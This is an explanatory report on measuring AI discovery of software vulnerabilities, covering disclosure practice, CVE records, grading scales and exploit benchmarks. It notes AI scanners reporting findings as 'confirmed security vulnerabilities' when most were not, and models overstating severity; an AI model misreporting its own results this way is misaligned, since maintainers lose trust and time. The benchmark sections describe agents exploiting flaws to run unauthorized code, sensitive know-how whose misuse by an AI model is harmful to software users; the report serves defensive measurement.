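# Measuring AI Discovery of Software Vulnerabilities and What It Says About Cyber Risk

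## Software vulnerabilities and how they are found, fixed and recorded

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to break its security, for instance to read private data, take over a machine or knock it offline. Most are ordinary programming mistakes. Since 2024, AI systems built on language models have found such flaws in software that people use, and in 2026 the number of vulnerabilities made public more than doubled. Companies and governments now treat counts of AI-found flaws as evidence about cyber risk. What such a count can show depends a good deal on whether it covers flaws that have been found, fixed or recorded.

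A Linux flaw nicknamed Copy Fail went through all of these stages. NewMaxx (2026), in *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, traced it back to 2017 in mainstream versions of Linux. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found it partly with the firm's AI-assisted scanner. On March 23, 2026, Lee reported it privately to the security team of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* gives the next steps. The kernel's maintainers, who are responsible for the software and its fixes, added a patch to the main version on April 1. The flaw received its number in the international list of vulnerabilities on April 22 and was publicly announced on April 29, when some major distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, had still not shipped the fix. On May 1, according to Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431*, the US cybersecurity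 agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalog of flaws that attackers have used.

The mistake was in the code for at least eight years, the maintainers fixed it in nine days, and a month after that some users still had no update to install. Such delays in getting a fix to users are normal. In large companies, a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI systems have done in vulnerability research. "Patched" therefore means only that the maintainer has made a fix. The fix may also be incomplete. In earlier research that the survey cites, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw.

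Attackers may find a flaw first and use it before the maintainer knows it exists. A vulnerability unknown to the maintainer is called a zero-day, and the term also refers to an attack that comes before a fix exists.

### Finding a flaw and confirming it

The oldest way to find vulnerabilities is for an expert to read the code and look for mistakes. These audits can catch subtle problems, but they are slow and few people have the skill to do them. Two kinds of tool automate part of this work. Static analysis examines code without running it and flags passages that match a dangerous pattern, such as copying data into a block of memory without checking that it fits. Fuzzing tools run the program and, as the security company Cogent explains, generate unexpected inputs to trigger crashes. They can try millions of inputs without supervision.

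Static analyzers raise many false alarms because they often cannot tell whether a suspicious piece of code could do harm in practice. A fuzzer finds crashes that really happened, but they may have no security consequence, and it misses flaws that never make the program visibly misbehave. According to Lbath and colleagues, these tools produced a large number of candidates, many of them false, which human experts then had to sort, prove and repair.

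Fuzzing and similar tests can miss a vulnerability even in code they run many times, because a test exposes a mistake only if it reaches the faulty line with values that make it fail. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an example from FFmpeg, a program that many other programs use to encode and decode video. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in a line of FFmpeg's code that automated tests had already run five million times.

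A language model can work more like the human auditor. It can read a function, infer what the programmer assumed about its input, and look for a way an outsider could break that assumption. The model by itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks results. With a scaffold, the model can search through files, run the program and try an input to see whether a suspected flaw is real. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic posted in May, describes a scaffold (which it calls a "harness") that maps the code, starts several subordinate agents to scan it, sorts their findings and writes the reports.

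AI systems have quickly taken on more of this work. Lbath and colleagues found that in 2024 models mostly carried out single steps in a process that people had designed, such as writing the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code under test. By the middle of 2025, some agents could find and prove a vulnerability in a given piece of software without human help.

"Proven" usually means that the agent has produced an input that triggers the flaw. An exploit is an input or program that makes use of the vulnerability, and writing one that gives an attacker something valuable may take much more work. A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but less good at exploiting them. Anthropic wrote in its May update that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities but were less effective than Mythos Preview at exploiting them.

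A suspected flaw is only a candidate until someone has checked it. For the open-source projects that Anthropic scans, the company or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses how serious it is, and then looks for an existing fix before writing to the maintainer. Some maintainers have asked to receive the unchecked candidates instead and do the checking themselves.

### Telling the maintainer, then everyone else

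Publishing a flaw as soon as it is found alerts attackers as well as users, but a finder who tells only the maintainer has no way to make the maintainer act. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and sets a deadline, commonly 90 days away, after which the details become public whether or not a fix exists. According to Anthropic, if a patch arrives early, the convention is to wait about 45 days after its release before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it.

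The arrangement assumes that flaws are hard to find, because keeping one secret for 90 days is safe only if nobody else is likely to discover it in that time. Lbath and colleagues quote one estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. If rediscoveries are spread evenly over the year, the chance of one within 90 days is between 1 and 2%.

Anthropic no longer trusts that assumption. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), posted on November 16, cut the company's window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. The change applies to reports made on or after January 1, 2027. Anthropic reasons that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that models can now help write the fixes. The company said it was seeing more rediscovery but gave no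 rate, so outsiders cannot yet compare its experience with the older 5.7% figure.

Maintainers may not be able to keep up. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a long-running disclosure program, has been between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. Anthropic's new policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, sets a much shorter deadline of 30 days, which the company concedes may put more pressure on maintainers. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace before it sends one project a large batch of reports. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days.

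The word "disclosed" has two meanings in this literature. Lbath and colleagues use it to mean made public, counting "disclosed" vulnerabilities from public records. Anthropic's May update uses it the same way when it calls disclosed vulnerabilities a lagging indicator, but then gives a number of bugs "disclosed" to maintainers, most of which were not yet public. Confusing the two meanings can make a reader wrong by a large factor. From here on, "reported" means told privately to the maintainer, and "published" means made public, usually through an entry in the CVE list.

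### CVE records, severity scores and known attacks

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a list that gives each published vulnerability an identifier, such as CVE-2026-31431 for Copy Fail, with a short description and references. The identifiers let people in different companies be sure they are talking about the same flaw. CyberDefenders' *Common Vulnerabilities & Exposures (CVE)* calls the list a naming layer and stresses that an entry is not a severity score.

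Hundreds of authorized issuers write these entries. The CVE Program began in 1999 and had 24 issuers in 2016. By 2026 it had 510 in 42 countries, according to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Many are software companies that issue records for their own products; others are open-source projects, national response teams or firms that run bug bounties. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the issuer closest to the product, often its maker, the first chance to assign a number. If the maker is not an issuer and either will not ask for a number or cannot be reached, the finder can apply to MITRE, the American nonprofit that acts as issuer of last resort.

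The rules also define what counts as one vulnerability, which affects any count of the records. Two flaws that a maintainer could fix independently should get separate records, but if ten products contain the same faulty shared code, they get one record. An issuer who is unsure whether two problems are separate should assign a single number. Issuers should assign a number whether or not a fix is available, so a new record doesn't mean that the flaw has been patched.

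Many real flaws never enter the list. Under the rules, issuers should not number flaws in products that were never publicly available, such as a company's internal software. Flaws that maintainers fix without telling anyone are also missing. Some entries, meanwhile, may not be vulnerabilities. The Linux kernel team assigns numbers because any bug might turn out to matter for security, and it knows that some of its entries will not, as jericho.blog's *what do 2025 cve numbers mean an intro* (2026) points out. That team was the third-largest issuer of 2025. A large issuer can therefore change the worldwide total by changing how it assigns numbers, even if the software stays the same.

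Severity is rated separately, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A score from 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high, and 9.0 or more as critical. According to Vectra AI's *CVE explained*, the US National Vulnerability Database adds these scores to CVE records after publication. Scoring takes judgment, and a finder and a maintainer may well disagree. The scores measure how bad an attack could be, not how likely one is.

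The standard reference for evidence of actual attacks is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of flaws confirmed in attacks (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Somebody has to notice and confirm an attack before a flaw is listed, so a flaw's absence from the catalog is weak evidence that nobody has used it. Still, attackers seem to use only a small share of published flaws, about 1.4% according to a figure from the security company VulnCheck, cited in KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026).

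Copy Fail shows how much the choice of publication date can change a measured interval. Its CVE entry, *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), gives a severity score of 7.8 and a publication date of April 22, a week before the public announcement. CISA listed the vulnerability on May 1, nine days after the entry's publication date and two days after the announcement. The listing shows that CISA had accepted by May 1 that an attack had occurred, but it doesn't give the date of the first attack.

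### From Big Sleep to 100,000 records

Google's agent Big Sleep reported zero-days in real software in 2024. In 2025, systems built for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, found and patched flaws in open-source projects, including some that the organizers had planted there. On April 7, 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, some of them in every major operating system and web browser. By November 13, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records published in 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025. (Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had the figure at 97,664 the next morning.)

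Anthropic gave a chosen group of defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, rather than putting the model on general sale. The aim was to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had models of similar ability. The launch partners named in Anthropic's April announcement were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations. It gave $2.5 million of the donations through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security bodies, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Most of the commitment was therefore credit for Anthropic's own product, with far less money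 for the people who would have to handle the findings.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would join the project, many of them in fields such as power, water and health care. In August, the company set up a fund with another $35 million in credits for securing open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October, it began moving Glasswing's members into a broader access program for security professionals.

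The 100,000 records reflect more than what AI can now do. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other causes of the rise, including issuers working through old backlogs and open-source projects getting sustained scrutiny for the first time. Individual discoveries are also hard to interpret. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for careful security. Maybe no earlier model could have found it, but maybe one would have if somebody had paid for enough attempts, or maybe hardly anyone had looked closely at that part of the code in years.

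The number of flaws found may rise because models got better, because people spent more on searching, or because nobody had searched the code properly before. These explanations lead to different forecasts. If models got better, they would keep finding flaws that older models missed, and would do so for attackers too once attackers had access. If spending rose, the count should rise and fall with budgets. If the code had been neglected, the count should fall once people have searched it.

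## Judging reports that AI found real bugs

All three explanations assume that the flaws in the count are real and that AI systems found them. Announcements are often vague on both points. According to Lbath and colleagues, published reports range from flagging suspicious code to delivering a fix that the maintainer accepted, with widely varying amounts of human help. Five questions make such claims easier to compare: what the system delivered, how much of the work people did, who confirmed the results, how many findings there were in total, and who could use the system at the time.

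In November 2026, Lbath and colleagues, three of whom work at the US standards institute NIST, published scales for grading the answers.

### What the system did and what people did

The scales apply to four separate tasks. Discovering means reporting a real vulnerability that nobody pointed the system to. Validating means taking a candidate from any source and either rejecting it or showing that it is real with an input or procedure that triggers it. Patching means fixing the cause without breaking the software. Validating a patch means accepting correct fixes and rejecting wrong ones, including those that pass the tests.

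Lbath and colleagues grade autonomy on each task from A0 to A5. They borrowed the idea from the levels of driving automation, which depend on how much the human driver still has to do.

| Level | What the system does | What is left for people |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | The whole task |
| A1 | Gives advice | Every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps | Specifying the steps |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task | Preparing each target, or stepping in when the agent gets stuck |
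| A4 | Completes the task on a given target | Choosing the target |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods | Nothing in the task |

A person who checks the results afterwards does not lower the level, since that check is how anyone learns whether the results are right.

Finders' own descriptions can be hard to place on this scale. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes Naveen Sunkavally, who found a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ with help from Anthropic's Claude and called the work 80% Claude and 20% "gift-wrapping by a human". Claude needed only a couple of basic prompts, but Sunkavally usually also sets up a running target on which it can test its findings. If he did so here, the discovery would be A3 regardless of the percentages, because a person prepared the target.

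### Precision and recall

Lbath and colleagues measure correctness as the share of a system's results that the recipient, such as a maintainer or an independent reviewer, judges to be correct. For discoveries, this is the system's precision. The other common measure is recall:

precision = findings that prove real ÷ all findings the system delivers

recall = vulnerabilities the system finds ÷ all vulnerabilities in the software

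Reviewers can measure a system's precision on real software by checking every finding it delivers, but they can't measure its recall because nobody has a full list of the software's flaws. Precision also gives a rough idea of how much human checking the results still need.

The correctness scale runs from C0 to C3. At C0, most results fail, and the autonomy level does not count. At C1, most hold up, though each is still worth checking. At C2, they hold up as often as an expert's would. Where nobody has published a rate for experts, Lbath and colleagues assume about 90%. C3 is expert precision on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. An agent that works alone on a given target with expert precision gets A4·C2.

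A system whose reports are mostly correct can still miss most of the flaws in the code. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested 24 pairings of a model with agent software on the same production code, running each pairing twice. The 48 runs found 265 distinct security flaws. The most precise pairing used the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. Only 5.5% of its security reports failed review, but it found an average of 50 flaws per run, or 19% of the 265. With another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, 15% of the reports failed, but an average run found 121 flaws, or 46%. Both percentages overstate the share of all flaws found if the code has others that every run missed, which is likely. The researchers' full list has 65 more confirmed findings, counting both ordinary bugs and security flaws, that none of the 48 runs found.

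Discarding doubtful findings is one way to raise precision, but it can lower recall. In the same experiment, each model rechecked its own reports before anyone else saw them. Galea Curmi and Wilde later reviewed 1,232 reports that the models had explicitly rejected, and classified 680 as correct and 541 as false. Many of the correct ones repeated a finding that the model had kept. Excluding those repeats, the pairings had discarded 455 confirmed findings and kept 3,979, so the filter removed about one in ten confirmed findings.

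### Who confirmed it and who could use it

Lbath and colleagues grade evidence from E1 to E3. E1 is a report by the organization that built the system. E2 is a report with details that others can check, such as named targets, advisories or logs. E3 is a result that an independent party has confirmed. They want further support for a small sample or a figure found only in the press. A report that covers hundreds of results and gives the denominator can be enough on its own to set a level. They treat benchmarks, which use targets prepared for the test, as supplementary evidence.

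The word "confirmed" needs care because some AI systems apply it to their own findings. In May 2026 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, received a report from a Claude Mythos Preview scan of curl's code. (Curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with tens of billions of installations.) The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). After some hours of review, curl's security team accepted one, which was of low severity. Three others described behavior that curl's documentation already explains, and one was a bug but not a vulnerability.

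People also disagree about the boundary. Someone reported a curl bug involving host names that begin with a dot and wanted a CVE number for it. The maintainers fixed the bug but refused the number because they thought the bug could hardly ever harm anyone. The finder appealed to MITRE, which sided with the maintainers in June 2026, more than four months after the dispute reached the project. The maintainer's verdict is usually the best one available, but it involves judgment about how people use the software.

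The last scale records who could use the system when it produced the result. T1 systems are available only inside the organization that built them, and T2 systems only to selected partners or through a sales contact. Anyone can sign up for a T3 system, and T4 covers open-weight models. The grade applies to the model and its scaffold together, so a private scaffold around a public model counts as private. A T1 result is weak evidence about what an ordinary security team or attacker could do at the time.

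### How the survey graded the evidence

Lbath and colleagues used these scales to map the highest level that systems had reached in 16 cells, one for each combination of the four tasks and four access tiers. AI agents did most of the work. The researchers and their agents gathered 53,057 sources, including papers, company reports, news stories and maintainers' accounts, and the agents marked 9,859 as relevant. A language model ranked the recent ones about real software by importance, and other agents read the top 1,100 in full. They had to support each grade with a sentence copied from the source. A script found 99.6% of these sentences word for word in the originals, which rules out nearly all invented quotations but doesn't show that the quotations support the grades.

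Two runs scored each cell. One began with the notes from the earlier reading, and the other searched for evidence from scratch. In 83% of comparisons, they agreed on whether a system had reached a given level. Then one agent argued for higher levels and another for lower ones, and a third judged their proposals without being told which agent had made each one. The third agent accepted 34 proposals, rejected 30 and left the rest for the authors to decide.

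Two of the authors then checked the agents' grades. They first scored the current state of the 16 cells themselves and agreed with the agents on the autonomy level of only 10 (63%). They used the disagreements to write rules for scoring evidence, and the agents rescored the whole map under those rules. In a second review, the authors agreed with the highest level in 15 of the 16 cells and with the level of 107 of the 119 individual steps they kept.

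The 63% is probably the better guide to how the agents would do without such coaching. By the second review, the agents were following the authors' own preferences, and the authors were looking at finished answers, which are easier to accept than to reach independently. But the two authors agreed on only 88% of the steps they both rated, so some disagreement may be unavoidable. The scoring agents also all ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and some of the most prominent claims in the map are about Anthropic's own model. That alone doesn't show bias, but agents built on another company's model could have been a useful comparison.

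The final map has 128 steps, each recording when a system first reached some combination of autonomy and correctness. Direct evidence from real software supports 85 of them. Another 35 rest on benchmarks, and 8 are inferences from one model to another. For 25 steps, nobody had published a rate, so the correctness category is based on other signs, such as fixes that maintainers had accepted.

### What the dated results show

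The clearest evidence about discovery comes from a handful of systems with a published success rate.

| Date | System | Result | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | RepoAudit, a code-auditing agent | Maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs it reported | A3·C2, E2 |
| June 2025 | XBOW, a commercial agent | Bug bounty programs judged 72% of 886 closed reports genuine | A4·C1, E1 |
| August 2025 | An agent for Android apps | The agent confirmed 97% of the zero-days it reported | A4·C2, E2 |
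| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, judged 90.6% of 1,752 findings valid | A4·C3, E3 |
| May 2026 | Aikido Attack, a commercial agent open to anyone | A security firm confirmed 96% of its findings | A4·C2, E3 |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with a published scaffold | 94.5% of its reports passed a review by another AI model and a practical test | A4·C2, E2 |

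Precision does not rise steadily through this list. The first system already had 94%, and the systems examined such different software that small differences in precision mean little. The later systems improved in other ways. RepoAudit needed some human help, but the later agents completed the task on their own. Mythos Preview still had a precision of around 90% on code that experts had studied for years. By October 2026, a model that anyone can download had reached expert precision on less heavily examined code.

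Some of the percentages are less reliable than they look. XBOW had sent 1,060 reports through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, and the 72% covers only the 886 that the bounty programs had closed. The rate for all 1,060 would be 60% if none of the other 174 proved genuine and 77% if all of them did. XBOW's staff had also reviewed the reports before sending them, so the rate reflects their judgment as well as the agent's. Lbath and colleagues write that the Android agent confirmed its own findings, and they do not say whether anyone else checked them.

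The Mythos Preview figure has much better outside support. Six independent security firms did most of the assessments, and Anthropic did a few. They assessed only findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these 1,752 findings, they judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. The model was therefore much better at identifying real flaws than at rating their severity.

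Lbath and colleagues also redrew the map without the E1 evidence, the reports that developers made about their own systems without checkable details. The first discoveries at A4 then date from August 2025 instead of June, because XBOW's result drops out. The number of cells at A4 or A5 falls from 14 to 13. The main conclusion about discovery survives, including expert precision at every access tier by November 2026. (The map's only A5 results come from agents that chose their own targets during evaluations in July 2026.)

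The evidence on fixing flaws is weaker. By October 2025, Google's agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, which helped establish A4·C1 for patching. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system for partners, reached expert precision in September 2026, with 0.53% of its fixes later undone. That rate is encouraging, but an incomplete fix may stay in place because nobody notices the remaining flaw. For checking patches, excluding the E1 reports moves the first A4 result from October 2025 to September 2026 and lowers the best result for publicly available systems to A3.

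### What maintainers received

While researchers were publishing these success rates, many maintainers were getting reports that were mostly wrong. Lbath and colleagues cite a figure that about 5% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl in 2025 were correct. That figure includes reports written without AI. Stenberg blamed the large number of worthless AI-written reports, and the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

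The 5% is compatible with the 97% for the Android agent. Researchers who publish a success rate have usually built a careful system and filtered its output. A public project receives reports from anyone who can paste a chatbot's answer into a form, and a cash reward encourages even people who cannot judge the answer to submit it. A high success rate for one system is therefore a poor predictor of the quality of the reports maintainers receive.

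The reports later improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg put the confirmed share at 15 to 16%, at least as high as in 2024, before the flood of AI-written reports. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and almost all of them showed signs of AI use. Twice as many reports with three times the confirmed share would mean about six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities.

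Curl had changed its reporting rules twice by then, which might have discouraged careless reporters. But people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Garrity, who works at VulnCheck, said the company received a flood of poor reports at the start of 2026, then better ones with no drop in volume. Better tools are the most natural explanation for a change in so many places at once. By October, Stenberg wrote that invented and nonsensical reports had been practically gone since spring.

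A confirmed share of 15% still sounds poor, but most of the other reports are not nonsense. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports described what the project calls "just a bug", a real mistake with no security consequence worth a CVE record. The difference is especially large in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), about a service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. On November 5 it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, rating one of them medium and the rest low. The maintainers judged them as follows:

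| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner's precision was 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting any real mistake. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many findings as vulnerabilities. Many AI-written reports depend on combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. Curl had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of these bugs might have counted a year earlier. The share of reports that curl confirms as vulnerabilities can therefore fall even if the reports are as good as before.

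This result is compatible with the 90.6% for Mythos Preview. The outside firms checked findings that the model had rated serious, in many projects, while curl received minor findings in code that several AI tools had already searched. Other reviews of curl have also had a low yield. In June 2026 an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues. According to Stenberg's weekly email of June 12, the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

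A scanner with low precision can still find something important. In September, Anthropic's scanner found a high-severity flaw in curl that Stenberg called one of the project's worst in a long time. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks. In a count of confirmed findings, this flaw has the same weight as any of the five minor ones from November.

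### Grading the DeepSeek result

Lbath and colleagues rely heavily on the 94.5% figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it is a useful claim to grade in full. They give it A4·C2, E2 and T4 for both discovering and validating vulnerabilities.

The system reported security flaws in a program that passes requests to AI models. Galea Curmi and Wilde call the program Conduit and keep its real name secret. The flaws were not public at the time, so the model was unlikely to be repeating published descriptions, and its reports clearly count as discovery. The case for validation is weaker because Lbath and colleagues require a demonstration that a real flaw can be triggered. The model was instructed to read the code without running it, and the demonstrations came from a separate review that all 24 pairings shared.

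People chose the program and the scanning software. The software picked out about 150 files that looked promising, and the model investigated them and rechecked its findings. The model needed no human help with this work, which supports A4. It did not choose its own target, which rules out A5.

Each new finding then went through a review by an AI model from a different family and an attempt to demonstrate the flaw in practice. This is a serious check, but Conduit's own developers did not judge the findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that maintainers might accept some of the risks or already have protections outside the code. Maintainers had also told them that the models usually overstated severity. Given the experience at curl, the rate might well have been lower if Conduit's developers had decided. However, using the scanning method on other projects has led to published CVE records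 for Axios and python-multipart, two widely used code libraries.

E2 seems a little generous. Galea Curmi and Wilde released their software, instructions and overall results, but withheld the program's name and the individual findings until the flaws could be fixed. Others can therefore repeat the method but cannot check the 94.5% figure. E1 does not quite fit either, because the two researchers did not build the DeepSeek model or the original scanner.

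The number of findings is small for such an important grade. An average run produced 50 confirmed flaws from about 53 reports, and three more rejections would have put it below the 90% threshold for C2. Its failure rate was also the lowest among 24 pairings, whose rates ranged up to 34.5%, and the best of many results tends to look worse in a repeat test. The April version of the same model had a failure rate of 26.3%, which would earn only C1. Still, the result is probably not just luck, because Qwen 3.8, a fairly small model, also met the 90% threshold and found nearly twice as many flaws as DeepSeek.

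Anyone can download both the model and the scanning software, so T4 is easy to accept. The C2 grade is less certain, and this experiment is the only direct evidence in the map that open-weight models have reached expert precision without human help. If later tests fail to reproduce it, the best direct result for open-weight discovery will be A4·C1, from April 2026, when Chrome's developers confirmed vulnerabilities reported by an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

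## What benchmarks of vulnerability discovery measure

Since nobody can measure recall on real software, benchmarks use flaws that people have already found and fixed. Researchers restore an old version of a program, hide the answer from an AI agent and see whether the agent can produce it. Every model is tested on the same flaws, so scores are easier to compare than counts of discoveries. But in most of the best-known benchmarks, researchers reveal part of the answer by telling the agent where to look or what is wrong, and in one they even supply an input that already triggers the flaw.

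### How a test with known answers works

AI companies often report scores on CyberGym (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,507 historical flaws from 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software. For each flaw, OSS-Fuzz had saved an input that triggered it. The researchers searched the project's history for the change that stopped the input from triggering the flaw, which gave them one version of the program with the flaw and one without.

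In the main test, the agent receives the code of the vulnerable version and a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The researchers run this input on the vulnerable and fixed versions with sanitizers, checks that stop a program with an error report when it does something dangerous, such as misusing memory. The agent succeeds if its input sets off a sanitizer in the vulnerable version but not in the fixed one. On the scales of Lbath and colleagues, this is validation rather than discovery, because the agent already has a description of the flaw.

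The description helps a great deal. On a harder level of CyberGym without one, GPT-4.1 triggered the intended flaw in only 3.5% of tasks, compared with about 9.4% in the main test. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, most published scores are still for the main test. The best systems scored about 20% when CyberGym came out in June 2025. Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%.

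Even a perfect score on CyberGym would show skill with only a limited range of flaws. The benchmark consists mainly of memory errors in C and C++ programs, and a fuzzer was able to find all of these errors. AI would probably be most useful for finding the flaws that fuzzers miss, and a model's score may not predict how well it would do on those.

### Tests that give less away

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 344 flaws from the Linux kernel and from V8 and SpiderMonkey, the engines that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. The agent is given the source files to examine, the type of flaw to look for and the kind of error to expect, but no description of the flaw itself. It then has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the flaw, without using a fuzzer. The agent does have to search for the flaw, but an auditor would not normally know that the files contain one, let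 alone which type. GPT-5.5 solved 77% of the Linux tasks and fewer than half of the tasks for each JavaScript engine, where an input reaches the faulty code less directly.

The agent can submit many inputs for each task, and one correct input is enough. On V8, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted 927 inputs and GPT-5.5 submitted 100. The final score does not reflect this difference, so it gives little indication of precision.

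Lee and colleagues had AI agents rebuild the old versions of the software, so newly published flaws can be added to their benchmark without someone preparing each one by hand. Lee and colleagues list ZeroDayBench, which also uses real flaws with CVE records, among the benchmarks that must be built by hand.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later test from the Berkeley group behind CyberGym, gives the agent no description of the flaw, only the code and the tools for building it. The agent must find a flaw, trigger it and fix it. GPT-5.4 triggered a crash in 67.9% of the 920 tasks, but its fix removed the intended flaw in only 22.2%. In most of the other successful runs, it had found and fixed a different flaw.

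Neither figure is a good measure of recall. The lower one counts finding a different real flaw as a failure. The higher one counts any sanitizer crash, however minor, and an old version of a program may contain several that are easy to trigger. The paper is also unclear about how much help the agents had. It describes agents in typical successful runs as starting from a description of the flaw, although under the stated setup they received none.

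All these tests rely on crashes or error reports, but many serious flaws produce neither. In one version of Graylog, a program for managing computer logs, a user with few rights could create an access token for an administrator, and the program treated this as a normal request. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 flaws of this kind. Hidden checks in each program record whether the agent achieved the forbidden effect. The benchmark also renames the software and removes other clues to its identity. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of six models, succeeded in 20% of tasks when it could only use the running program and 27% when it could also read the code. Each attempt had a limit of 20 minutes and $5, so a longer search might find more.

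*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, doesn't need known vulnerabilities. The researchers ran fuzzers on 16 programs and recorded inputs that reached new branches, the places where a program chooses between two paths. They picked 60 branches and asked agents to write an input that would take the required path at each one. Scoring is objective because the researchers already have an input that works. But the code at the branch may have no flaw. The test measures whether a model can reach a chosen piece of code, which helps to prove a suspected flaw. It doesn't measure whether the model would have suspected the flaw in the first place.

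In a separate, open-ended part of SWE-Test, five Chinese models searched 11 programs for 12 hours each. They started with the inputs that a fuzzer had collected in 72 hours, so the easy parts of the code were already covered. Together they found 13 distinct confirmed bugs in six programs, a count that includes ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. The official score is based on how much new code a model's inputs reach, which is an imperfect substitute for finding bugs. For example, in CPython, the standard version of Python, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the most new code but found no bugs, while Qwen3.8-Max-Preview reached less and found two.

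FrontierCyber, from the AI security company Irregular, is probably closer to what a skilled attacker does. It uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no prescribed route, though some tasks can involve a known flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days during the test, but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest group.

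### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

Two prominent benchmarks from May 2026 test what agents can do after a flaw has been found. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) covers 41 flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, and gives the agent a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. The agent is scored on how far it gets through 16 steps, from running the faulty code to making the engine run code of the attacker's choice, with the engine's normal defenses switched on. All nine models reached the faulty code in nearly every task, as expected given that the patch shows where it is. Mythos Preview reached the final step on 18 flaws, while GPT-5.5 reached it on one, and only with OpenAI's own scaffold.

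*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, but withholds the patch. The agent must turn this into an exploit that runs unauthorized code, and it proves success by retrieving a secret value. A second AI agent then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. With common defenses switched off and a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. *ExploitGym* then reran the successful tasks with defenses on, and Mythos Preview's total fell to 45.

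ExploitGym also provides some incidental evidence about discovery. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one supplied. GPT-5.5 did the same in 90 tasks. In some cases the agent judged the supplied flaw useless and looked for another. These flaws may not be new discoveries, since the software was old and the models may already have known about them.

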